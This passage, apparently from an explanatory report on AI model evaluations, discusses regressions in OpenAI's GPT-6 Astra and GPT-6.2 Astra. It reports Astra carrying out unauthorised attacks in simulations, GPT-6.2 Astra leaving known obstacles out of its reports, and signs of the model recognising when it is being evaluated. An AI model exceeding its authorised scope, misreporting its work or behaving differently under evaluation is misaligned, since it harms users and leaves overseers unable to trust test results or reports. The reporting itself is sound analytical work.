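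The public evidence consists of press accounts without scores, sample sizes or margins of error, so outsiders can't tell how large the regression was or whether it would have appeared in ordinary use. Evaluations of the model's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, also show that results can depend on the test. OpenAI had found Astra better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope, but Mint reports that the UK AI Security Institute found Astra more likely to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations.

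OpenAI later released GPT-6.2 Astra, which had a milder problem of the same kind. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the company's finding that it performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being evaluated, which makes a good pre-release score weaker evidence of how it will behave in a customer's repository.
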